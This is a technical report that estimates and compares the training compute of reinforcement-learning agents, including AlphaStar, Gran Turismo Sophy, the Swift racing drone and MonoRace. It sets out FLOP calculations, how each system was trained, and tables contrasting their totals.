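Going through all the human games once would take about 17 hours at the speed at which one league agent updated its weights. Ten passes would add less than 1 per cent to the total, and a hundred would add about 7 per cent. The human games contain about 18 years of play, while each league agent played for roughly 1,100 years. The human games therefore made a very large difference to the result, although they were a small amount of data and took little compute to learn from.

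Longer training in the league brought diminishing returns. DeepMind also tested the agents after 27 days. By then training had used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the agents were rated within the top 0.5 per cent of players. The remaining 17 days took another 8 × 10^22 FLOP and moved them, on average, into the top 0.15 per cent.

The game itself ran on CPUs, about 150 per agent with 28 cores each. That makes about 50,400 cores across the league, close to the 51,200 CPUs that ran Dota 2 for Rerun. Each agent played 16,000 matches at a time.

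### A later agent on less hardware

*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft II agent that also combined imitation with league training. It used 144 V100 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores on Tencent's cloud service, and the main run lasted 57 days. At the same 33 per cent utilisation:

144 × 57 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.33 ≈ 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a seventh of AlphaStar's total. Near the end of training, the agent won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players, even though a remote connection added to its delay.

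TStarBot-X's higher win rate isn't comparable with AlphaStar's 61 wins in 90 games, because its Grandmaster opponents all played Zerg, whereas AlphaStar played as and against every race and met opponents the ladder chose to match its rating. Twelve games against two people are also too few to place TStarBot-X on the ladder. A fairer comparison of compute is with the 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP that AlphaStar's league used for each race, and TStarBot-X used a little under half that amount.

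## Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI built for the PlayStation 4 game Gran Turismo Sport. In 2021 it set faster laps than three of the game's best drivers and beat a team of four others in head-to-head races. It learned on a single GPU, and one training run took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/3,000 of the compute used to train OpenAI's Rerun.

### Driving and racing

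Sophy chooses ten times a second how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake. Both choices are numbers on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, so there is no list of moves to search as there is in Go. The game models tyre grip, air resistance and the slipstream behind other cars, and its fastest cars exceed 300 km/h.

The agent receives data from the game's software interface instead of seeing the screen. According to *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), the interface sends it the car's velocity, acceleration, tyre loads and tyre slip. It also sends 60 points along each edge and the centre line of the track, covering about the next six seconds of driving. Other cars appear as single points with a position, velocity and acceleration.

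Some of this gives Sophy an advantage over people, who have to judge distances by eye and can't see behind them as clearly as ahead. It also reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for a professional athlete. But it still set superhuman lap times when the researchers retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, so its reaction time doesn't explain its speed. People had the advantage of being able to change gear by hand, and their wheels and pedals sent the game a signal 60 times a second, which made their steering and braking smoother than Sophy's.

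Racing against others involves rules that the game can't fully enforce. Human judges, called stewards, decide who was at fault in a collision, and their decisions depend on context. The researchers tried to write this judgement into the reward, but test drivers and stewards found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team settled on penalising Sophy for every collision, whoever caused it, with extra penalties for the worst kinds. According to Sony AI's retrospective *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026), the agent was still ramming opponents a week before its first public race, and the team had to change the rewards and train new agents within that week.

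### Soft actor-critic

Sophy's learning algorithm is a version of soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the car takes a particular action now and then continues under the current policy. Training adjusts the actor to maximise the average of:

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)

Q is the critic's estimate for action a in situation s, and π is the probability that the actor gives to that action. The second term, the "soft" part, rewards the actor for staying unpredictable, which keeps it exploring. Sophy's α is only 0.01, so the effect is small. As a hypothetical example, if the critic's estimates for two lines through a corner are equal, the best policy takes each line half the time. If one estimate is 0.03 higher, the best policy takes that line about 20 times as often as the other.

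The critic's training target is the reward from the next seven steps plus the critic's own estimate of what follows. Each step further ahead counts for 0.9896 times as much as the one before, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value, and one 30 seconds away for about 4 per cent (own arithmetic). Two critics are trained together, and the target uses the lower of their estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate future reward.

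Sony AI extended soft actor-critic to predict a range of outcomes instead of only the average, and the full name of the resulting algorithm is quantile-regression soft actor-critic. For example, if an overtaking move gains 10 points nine times in ten and ends in a crash worth −50 the tenth time, an ordinary critic would learn the average, 4. Sophy's critic outputs 32 numbers, of which about three would be near −50 and the rest near 10. The actor still aims for the best average, but learning the whole range evidently improved the estimates. Without this addition, the agent wasn't faster than the best human on the Lago Maggiore track.

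### Learning from a game that can't be sped up

Gran Turismo Sport runs only on PlayStations and only at normal speed. Most research simulators can run faster on better hardware, and a Go program can play as fast as its chips allow, but an hour of driving on a PlayStation takes an hour. The remedy was to run several consoles with up to 20 cars each. With 20 consoles collecting data, Sophy could make at most:

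20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 decisions a second

Rerun learned from about 340,000 time steps a second, each with five heroes (own arithmetic). Sophy had much less experience to learn from, but its algorithm, soft actor-critic, can reuse old data, whereas OpenAI Five's needed fresh games. Old data stays useful because the critic estimates the value of individual actions, so it matters less which version of the policy took them. Sophy's replay buffer, a store of recent experience, held 10 million steps, which took the consoles about 40 minutes to fill even at full speed.

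More driving doesn't necessarily teach the agent the right skills. To practise a slingshot pass, in which a car gathers speed in an opponent's slipstream and then pulls out to overtake, the agent needs an opponent in the right place on a long straight, which may not happen even once in a race. With help from a retired competitive player, the team chose situations likely to decide a race and had the agent start from many variations of them. The training situations included crowded starts, slipstream passes and a difficult final chicane, as well as ordinary driving with zero to seven opponents nearby.

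All of these scenarios ran throughout training. The buffer stored data from each scenario in a separate table, and each batch drew a fixed share from every table. Without fixed shares, chance variation in the batches could make the agent lose a skill between rounds of training.

Pure self-play didn't work for Sophy. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself will run into the back of that car. Its training opponents therefore included earlier agents and the game's own slower computer drivers. Some of the compute behind the final agent went into training its opponents, as with AlphaStar's exploiters, and the total for one run doesn't include it.

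### Results

In July 2021, three top drivers tried to beat Sophy's lap times with no other cars on the track. They could see a "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

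Records from many more players support the result. On Seaside and Sarthe, each of 100 laps by Sophy was faster than the best lap in records covering about 12,000 and 9,000 players, respectively. The gap was smaller on Maggiore, where Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds after studying Sophy's driving, slightly faster than Sophy's average of 114.208 seconds in Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022).

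Racing in traffic was harder. Four of Japan's best players raced as a team against four copies of Sophy on the same three tracks, with double points for the last race, at Sarthe. On 2 July 2021 the human team won 86–70, although Sophy took first place in two of the three races. The researchers then enlarged the network, changed the training scenarios and rewards, and improved the mix of opponents. Sophy won the rematch on 21 October 104–52, and Sophy cars finished first and second in every race. At Sarthe, the Sophy car that started in front fell to last place after colliding with a human driver, then recovered to win.

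Three races against four people are a small sample, and the researchers chose Sophy's policies carefully, saving thousands of versions during training, putting them through skill tests and tournaments, and asking test drivers for their opinions. At Sarthe they used one policy for the start and another after 2,100 metres. The time trials are strong evidence of superhuman driving. The October races show that Sophy could beat champions in traffic, but they give little indication of how large its advantage was. Sophy also remained weak at strategy.

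### Compute for one run

Each agent trained on one V100 GPU or half of a newer A100. Each time-trial agent also used ten PlayStations for about 8 days, and each agent for racing in traffic used 21 for 7 to 12 days. Wurman and colleagues don't give a total in FLOP.

For a hardware-time estimate, the main question is number format. NVIDIA (2019) rates the V100 at up to 1.57 × 10^13 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and at 1.25 × 10^14 for its tensor cores, which multiply blocks of less precise numbers. Assuming a V100 and 40 per cent utilisation (own arithmetic here and below):

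7 days, 32-bit: 7 × 86,400 s × 1.57 × 10^13 × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP

12 days, 32-bit: 12 × 86,400 s × 1.57 × 10^13 × 0.4 ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP

12 days, tensor cores: 12 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 5.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Counting operations helps to decide between them. Sophy's actor and critics each have four layers of 2,048 units. If the input is about 600 numbers, 540 of which describe the track, each network has about 1.4 × 10^7 weights and takes 2.8 × 10^7 FLOP per forward pass.

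The usual factor of 3 is far too low here, because every update involves several networks. The published pseudocode shows which ones run:

| Part of one update | Forward passes | Backward work, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next action, for the critics' target | 1 | 0 |
| Updating the actor, which two critics judge | 3 | 4 |
| Updating two critics, using two older copies as targets | 4 | 4 |
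| Total | 8 | 8 |

Each sample therefore takes the equivalent of 16 forward passes. An update uses 1,024 samples, and 6,000 updates make an epoch:

16 × 2.8 × 10^7 × 1,024 × 6,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP per epoch

The number of epochs is the weak point. Wurman and colleagues don't state it for the agents that raced, but one of their charts follows a skill up to epoch 2,000. If training stopped there:

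2.8 × 10^15 × 2,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP

This falls within the 32-bit range and implies a plausible utilisation of 34 to 58 per cent. The same work on tensor cores would imply a utilisation of only 4 to 7 per cent. The pseudocode also uses 32-bit numbers where it specifies a format, so the lower hardware estimates are more likely to be right. Even at full 32-bit speed for 12 days, a V100 could have finished only about 5,900 epochs, or 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

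Choosing actions added little to Sophy's training compute. Training involved 4,000 decisions a second for 12 days, and at one forward pass each, these took 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 2 per cent of the compute used for learning. For AlphaGo Zero, choosing moves took more than 99 per cent of the total. The share is smaller for Sophy because it doesn't search and because, over 2,000 epochs, it learned from each step at least three times on average.

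Training one agent probably took about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Each agent drives only one car on one track, so the October event needed at least three agents, or about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in total.

When the researchers repeated the Maggiore time-trial training from 15 random starting points, every run reached superhuman performance, most within 10 days and the slowest in 25. Sony AI reports that the agent could complete laps after an hour, matched the game's own drivers after eight hours, and was near the top 10 per cent of players after a day. It spent another eight to ten days cutting the last few seconds from its lap times. By the end it had driven for more than 45,000 hours, or about five years, whereas OpenAI Five played for about 45,000 years.

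### The consoles and the research pool

The FLOP total leaves out the game itself, which took between 147 and 252 console-days per racing agent. The usual rating for the original PlayStation 4's graphics chip is 1.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that speed, 21 consoles could do:

21 × 12 × 86,400 s × 1.84 × 10^12 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP

At full capacity, the consoles would have used seven times the learning compute, but this is an upper bound. Nobody has published how much of the chip's capacity the game used, and much of a graphics chip's work is rendering images, which Sophy did not receive. If the consoles ran at a seventh of their capacity, simulation took as much compute as learning. The total compute for a run could therefore plausibly be double the 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP used for learning, or at most several times that.

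Sony AI had access to more than 1,000 PlayStation 4s in its parent company's data centres, though no single agent needed them all. The consoles served the whole research project and, as Sony AI's *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy* (2022) explains, let the team try many ideas in parallel. Gran Turismo's *Technology* page describes hundreds of experiments running at once.

The console pool allows a rough guess at the compute used in development. It opened in January 2021, about 290 days before the October race. A thousand consoles would support 48 runs at a time if each run used 21 consoles, or 100 if each used ten. If the consoles were always busy and each run used one V100 at 40 per cent utilisation, the GPUs did between 7.5 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The real figure could be lower, because the team gained access to the consoles gradually, or higher, if there really were hundreds of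 runs at once.

On this guess, working out how to train Sophy took more than a thousand times as much compute as training it once. For OpenAI Five, the ratio was at least five. The convention of counting only the final run therefore understates Sophy's total compute by a larger factor than OpenAI Five's. Sophy's development as a whole probably took about as much compute as Rerun.

### Agents that drive by camera

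Sophy's inputs would be hard to obtain in a real car, which has no interface that reports every rival's exact position. In later research, Sony AI replaced these inputs with a camera view. Imamura, Seno and colleagues had already reached expert level from screen images in *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but their agent was about three seconds a lap slower than the best players.

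*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) closed that gap for time trials. Its agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image and 17 measurements that a car could make itself, such as its speed. On each of three tracks, the agent beat the fastest of more than 130,000 players, in 94 per cent of its laps on one track and nearly all of them on the others. During training the critic also received the exact shape of the track, but only the actor drives, so the agent races without that information. The agent couldn't complete a lap at a different time of day from the one it had trained on.

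In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) added opponents. Their agent started last in a field of 20 and usually won on all three tracks. Its memory lets it keep track of cars outside the picture, and without that memory it couldn't overtake anyone. The paper calls the agent "champion-level", but the other 19 cars were the game's own drivers. A former world champion raced the same field separately, and the agent generally won by larger margins than he did.

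| | Sophy, racing | Vasco and colleagues, time trial | Lee and colleagues, racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoles | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Samples per update | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| Epochs | about 2,000 (assumed) | 2,000 to 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Learning compute (own arithmetic) | 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP | 8 × 10^18 to 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP | up to 3 × 10^19 FLOP |

The last figure assumes that an epoch was still 6,000 updates, as it was for Vasco and colleagues, which may be too many. The replay buffer of 5 million steps filled up after about 2,000 epochs, and 20 consoles with one camera car each could fill it in seven hours at normal speed. Each epoch would then have lasted about 12 seconds, too short for 6,000 updates on one ordinary GPU. But the consoles paused the game to wait for each action, so they may have run much slower. Either way, learning to drive from images seems to have taken at most a few times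 as much compute as Sophy, and less than a tenth of what MuZero used for one Atari game.

Sophy has been a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023, and by the 2026 retrospective it could drive well over 500 cars. Sony AI gives no compute figures for these versions. The retrospective also describes an attempt to automate reward design, which took people years for the original Sophy. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the results guide the next reward function. Sony AI says the resulting agents can compete with Sophy. Each attempt requires training another agent, so this approach replaces some of the researchers' work with compute.

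## The Swift racing drone

Swift is an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs. In 2022 it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real track. Training its control policy took 50 minutes on a desktop computer, plus a shorter round of fine-tuning. The training used about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly as much as AlphaGo Zero used to choose six moves in a practice game. Hand-built software and measurements from real flights supplied much of what the policy would otherwise have had to learn.

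### From camera to motors

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of gates at up to 100 km/h or more, guided by video from an onboard camera. Swift flies without a pilot and does all its computing on board. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe a chain of five parts:

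1. A visual-inertial estimator works out the drone's position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second, from the movement of features in the camera image and from sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Its small errors add up, so the estimate drifts.
2. A gate detector, which is a neural network, finds the corners of the gates in the camera images. Software compares them with a map of the track to calculate where the drone is.
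3. A Kalman filter uses the gate measurements to correct the drift.
4. The control policy, a second neural network, chooses the thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes. Human pilots give the same commands.
5. A standard flight controller turns those commands into motor signals.

The Kalman filter weighs two uncertain estimates against each other. As an invented example, suppose the estimator puts the drone 10.0 metres along a straight and the gate corners put it at 10.6. If the variance (a measure of uncertainty) is 0.09 for the first figure and 0.03 for the second, the filter moves this fraction of the way towards the second:

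0.09 / (0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75

The corrected position is 10.0 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 10.45 metres.

After this processing, the policy takes only 31 numbers as input. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and four give the previous action. Two layers of 128 units each turn these inputs into four outputs.

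As with OpenAI Five, reward shaping makes learning easier. At every step, the agent earns points for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly, and it loses 5 points for a crash. Keeping the gate in view earns points because the position estimate is more accurate when a gate is visible.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

The policy learned in a simulator, using proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm as OpenAI Five. A racing simulator is never quite accurate, though. Real air pushes the drone in ways the equations miss, and real position estimates contain errors, especially when fast flight blurs the images. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for both:

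1. They trained a first policy in simulation.
2. They flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds, or three full runs. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with cameras around the hall, gave the policy its exact position.
3. They compared the recording with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own position estimates, and added the differences to the simulator.
4. They trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

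Errors in the forces were mostly repeatable, so the simulator finds the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and applies their average error. As an invented example, if the real drone accelerated about 0.5 m/s² less than predicted in those moments, the simulator subtracts 0.5 m/s² from its prediction. The estimator's errors were more random, so the researchers fitted Gaussian processes to them. These statistical models can generate many plausible patterns of error, and the policy practised with a variety of them.

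In simulated tests with realistic errors, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's corrected policy with a policy without corrections, a policy trained with random variations in the simulator, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. Only Swift completed a lap, although the conventional controller had been the quickest under ideal conditions. The comparison was partly unfair because only Swift had used the real flight data. The alternatives did better when given the same model of estimation errors, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

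A second round of real flights and fine-tuning changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds, so 50 seconds of data was enough for this step. The simulator already relied on other real data, using motion-capture recordings from the same track to model air resistance and flight logs to model the battery and flight controller.

### Racing the champions

The track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres, and each race lasted three laps. The human pilots had a week to practise on it, with drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift.

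| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than any human pilot's. The drone gained most at the start and in tight turns. Some of this advantage came from reacting in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, although its camera took only 30 images a second and theirs took 120.

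Swift's win record is less decisive than its times. A drone with an even chance in every race would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this section). Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. Swift had no information about the other drone and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. The results support calling it champion-level, but they aren't strong evidence that it was better than the best humans at winning races.

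### Two estimates a hundredfold apart

Training took 10^8 steps of simulated flight, which ran in 50 minutes on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning took another 2 × 10^7 steps. At 100 steps per simulated second, the two stages total about two weeks of flying, compared with about five years of driving for Sophy. The simulator ran more than 300 times faster than real time, which Sophy's PlayStations couldn't do.

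The RTX 3090's usual rating is 3.56 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 50 minutes come to:

3,000 s × 3.56 × 10^13 × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10^16 FLOP

At 30 per cent, the result is 3.2 × 10^16. Fine-tuning would add a fifth if it ran at the same speed.

A count of training operations has to include two networks, the policy and a value network. The value network received the drone's exact position, velocity and orientation in addition to the policy's inputs, so it probably had 46 inputs.

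Policy: 31 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 4 ≈ 20,900 weights

Value network: 46 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 × 1 = 22,400 weights

Together they have about 43,000 weights, so one forward pass through both takes about 8.7 × 10^4 FLOP. Running them once for each of the 1.2 × 10^8 steps took about 1.0 × 10^13 FLOP. Learning took three times that for every pass through the data:

| Passes through each batch (assumed) | Total | Implied utilisation over an hour |
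|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^13 FLOP | 0.03% |
| 10 | 3 × 10^14 FLOP | 0.25% |
| 30 | 9 × 10^14 FLOP | 0.7% |

Even the highest of these totals is less than a thirtieth of the lower hardware-time estimate, because the networks were far too small to keep the graphics card busy. The simulator flew 100 drones at once, and advancing them all by one step took about 3 milliseconds on average, including learning. Choosing the 100 actions takes about 4.2 × 10^6 FLOP, which the card could do at full speed in about a ten-millionth of a second. Nearly all the time must have gone into simulating flight, moving data and starting thousands of tiny calculations.

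Simulation took a lot of time but probably not many FLOP. Even at 10^5 operations per step, a generous guess for a few equations of motion, it would add only 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP. The operation count, about 3 × 10^14 FLOP with ten passes, is therefore the better estimate for Swift. The hardware-time figure of 3 to 4 × 10^16 FLOP is best treated as an upper limit, because it is based on the 30 or 40 per cent utilisation typical of much larger networks.

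### What the total leaves out

The total covers only the control policy, and training the gate detector may have taken more. A rough count of the detector's layers gives about 10^9 FLOP per image, some 25,000 times as much as one decision by the policy. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, trained a similar detector for a later drone with 100 passes through 3,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones. If Swift's training was similar:

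3 × 10^9 × 4,000 × 100 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP

That is about four times the policy's total, though the sum would still be tiny beside Sophy's 5.5 × 10^18.

The other omissions can't be meaningfully measured in FLOP. People designed the visual-inertial estimator and the Kalman filter, and mapped the track. Collecting the corrections required a hall with motion capture, although Swift raced without it. The policy and the corrections were also specific to one track, so a new track would require training another policy and collecting new corrections.

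Swift built on years of work on earlier drones. Bahnam and colleagues recount that top speeds in the first autonomous competitions rose from 0.6 m/s in 2016 to 2.5 m/s in 2019. In a separate 2019 contest, the winner from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) peaked at 9.2 m/s and the Zurich team came second. Both teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Three years later, Swift reached about 22 m/s using the gate-detection method from Zurich's 2019 entry.

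This engineering reduced what the policy had to learn in training. A policy that is given its position doesn't have to learn to work it out from images, and one trained in an accurate simulator needs less practice at handling unexpected conditions. Swift's total therefore covers learning only one part of the task, which people had already made easier. Later drones give some idea of how much more compute training takes when people do less of this engineering.

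### Racing without motion capture

In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held a contest that gave teams much less chance to prepare. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and allowed no motion capture or precise measurement of the track. TU Delft's entry, MonoRace, won the time trial and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

MonoRace flew two laps in 16.59 seconds in its semi-final, faster than the best knockout times of its last two opponents, which were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. The head-to-head results are harder to interpret because none of the three humans recorded a finishing time against it, and MonoRace did not record one in the final either.

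MonoRace's policy has three layers of 64 units, or roughly 10,000 weights, about half as many as Swift's. It sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Without motion capture, the team couldn't measure the simulator's errors as Kaufmann and colleagues had. Instead, it used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random so that the policy learns to fly many variants of the drone. For most of its policies, the team varied nearly every setting by 40 to 50 per cent. This method had failed in Swift's simulated tests, but those tests randomised around a much cruder model of the drone. MonoRace's success suggests that wide randomisation around a good model can replace the motion-capture data.

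The team trained several policies during the competition, so a single run can't have taken more than a few days. The team spent much of its effort on hand-built fixes rather than training. Hard manoeuvres pushed the acceleration sensor past its limit and caused crashes, so the team wrote software that switched to predicted accelerations whenever the readings became implausible. One policy completed two of four flights without this fix and three of three with it.

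In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, Christophe De Wagter of TU Delft said that the team wanted to see "how much intelligence we could extract from very limited resources". He was referring to the drone's sensors and computers, which limit the size of the finished network but not the compute used to train it.

An entrant that relied on planning its path was much slower than MonoRace. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the time trial, while MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the competition track.

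Human pilots regained the title in January 2026. According to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), MinChan Kim won a best-of-nine final that went to the last race. TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, ahead of TU Delft's 12.832. TU Delft won the main race between several drones. MonoRace had crashed into another team's drone in that event the year before.

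Researchers still use motion capture to study racing tactics. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies that learned by racing each other flew real drones without fine-tuning. Their best lap was 5.10 seconds, against 5.19 for a champion-level pilot. But the drones got their own and their opponents' positions from 42 cameras around the hall, so the result is little evidence of how well they would race with onboard sensors alone.

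### Learning to fly from images

Other researchers have tried to replace the hand-built estimator with learning. Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Fly*, used DreamerV3, the algorithm that found diamonds in Minecraft, to train a policy that flies from pixels alone. The policy flew a real drone at up to 9 m/s, but the images it received were computer renderings of the drone's surroundings, not pictures from its camera.

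*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) got closer to racing conditions with a related algorithm. A separate network marks which pixels belong to gates, and the policy turns those rough outlines into motor commands. The system runs entirely on the drone and reached 21 m/s, about as fast as Swift. Verraest and colleagues think it is likely champion-level, but only races against people could confirm that.

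Four policies with published training times show roughly what this costs:

| Policy | What it receives | Task | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Estimated position and speed | Racing on one track | 50 minutes on an RTX 3090, plus fine-tuning |
| SkyDreamer | Gate outlines | Racing on a known track | About 50 hours on half an A100 |
| Generalist racer | Position and speed, or images | Racing on unfamiliar tracks | 2 hours, or 18 hours from images |
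| HyperDrone | Images | Turning to face a target | About 4 hours on an RTX 5090 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, SkyDreamer's 50 hours of training would have used between 7 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, depending on the number format. That is roughly 16 to 260 times the hardware-time estimate for Swift, which is the fairer comparison because it assumes the same utilisation. The upper end would be about twice the compute used to train Sophy.

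The generalist racer comes from *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), which gives a second measure of how much preparation reduces training. Learning from images took nine times as long as learning from known positions, and learning to race on unfamiliar tracks also took more practice. Without a track-specific policy, the generalist kept improving for about 5 × 10^8 steps, while two simpler training methods levelled off within about 2.5 × 10^7. The generalist therefore trained for about 20 times as many steps as the simpler methods, but only five times as many as Swift did originally.

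*HyperDrone* (2026) describes a much easier task than racing, but its policy worked on a real drone using only camera images. The same training would take 15 hours on an older consumer card with 8 GB of memory. None of these systems yet combines learning from images, flying unfamiliar tracks and beating champions, so the compute needed for all three is unknown.

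## Why the six totals differ so widely

The central estimates range from about 3 × 10^14 FLOP for Swift to 3 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, a factor of a billion. Most of that gap comes from the size of the networks and how they process their inputs, and little from the amount of practice.

| System | Task | Weights | Low (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Method | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
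| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | Go | 4.6 × 10^7 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | OpenAI's survey (low), operation count (high) | Test games between versions |
| MuZero (2019) | Go | 4 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^22 | Both methods, with an assumed length of training | Running the games |
| MuZero (2019) | One Atari game | 5 × 10^7 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^20 | Hardware time (low), operation count (high) | Running the game |
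| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 7.6 × 10^22 | 9.8 × 10^22 | Published count of updates, plus an estimate for acting | Running the game, earlier versions |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | 1.4 × 10^8 | 1 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | Hardware time | Running the game, imitation stage |
| Gran Turismo Sophy (2022) | Simulated car racing | 1.4 × 10^7 per network | 3.8 × 10^18 | 6.5 × 10^18 | Hardware time, checked by operation count | The consoles, training the opponents |
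| Swift (2023) | Real drone racing | 4.3 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^16 | Operation count (low), hardware time (high) | Gate detector, hand-built position estimate |

The weights for AlphaGo Zero and MuZero are this report's own calculations, as are all others in this section unless a source is named. Swift has by far the widest range because its networks left the graphics card almost idle. An estimate based on hardware time alone would put Swift above 10^16 FLOP and the spread across all six totals at a factor of about ten million.

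Training compute normally varies widely among game-playing systems. Epoch AI found that training compute for vision and language systems grew steadily between 2009 and 2022, but found no consistent trend among 13 game systems. Epoch AI suggests that different games may in effect be different fields, each with its own relation between compute and performance.

### Many cheap decisions or a few expensive ones

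Training compute equals the number of decisions an agent made in training times the average compute per decision, including the compute for learning. The table below splits each total this way. It uses Rerun in place of OpenAI Five because Rerun's settings stayed fixed. The acting and learning shares cover only the compute used by the networks.

| System | Decisions | FLOP per decision | Acting | Learning | Simulating |
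|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 6 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^13 | over 99% | 0.2% | Negligible |
| MuZero, Go | 3 × 10^9 | 1 × 10^13 | 98% | 2% | Negligible |
| MuZero, one Atari game | 5 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^10 | 88% | 12% | Not published |
| Rerun | 9 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^9 | 28% | 72% | 2.8 million CPU-days |
| AlphaStar | 1 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^11 | about half | about half | 2.2 million core-days |
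| Sophy | 4 × 10^9 | 1 × 10^9 | 2% | 98% | At most 7 times the learning |
| Swift | 1.2 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^6 | 3% | 97% | About 4% of the network total |

AlphaGo Zero and Rerun both have large totals, but for different reasons. Rerun made about 1,400 times as many decisions as AlphaGo Zero, which used about 27,000 times as much compute per decision, nearly all of it for search.

Rerun and Sophy used similar amounts of compute per decision. Rerun's total is some 3,000 times larger almost entirely because it made about 2,000 times as many decisions. The consoles Sophy practiced on ran too slowly for it to make that many.

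The number of agents trained also multiplies the total, by 12 for AlphaStar's league and by 57 for MuZero's full set of Atari games.

### AlphaGo Zero against Swift

The largest gap in the table breaks down into four factors:

| Factor | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Swift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.6 × 10^7 | 4.3 × 10^4 | 1,060 |
| Times each weight is used per evaluation | 361 | 1 | 361 |
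| Evaluations per decision, including learning | 1,603 | 31 | 52 |
| Decisions in training | 6.1 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 51 |
| Total, at 2 FLOP per use of a weight | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^9 |

The first two rows depend on the network, and together they account for between five and six of the nine orders of magnitude. AlphaGo Zero applies the same weights at each of the 361 points on the board, while Swift's policy processes a short list of numbers once.

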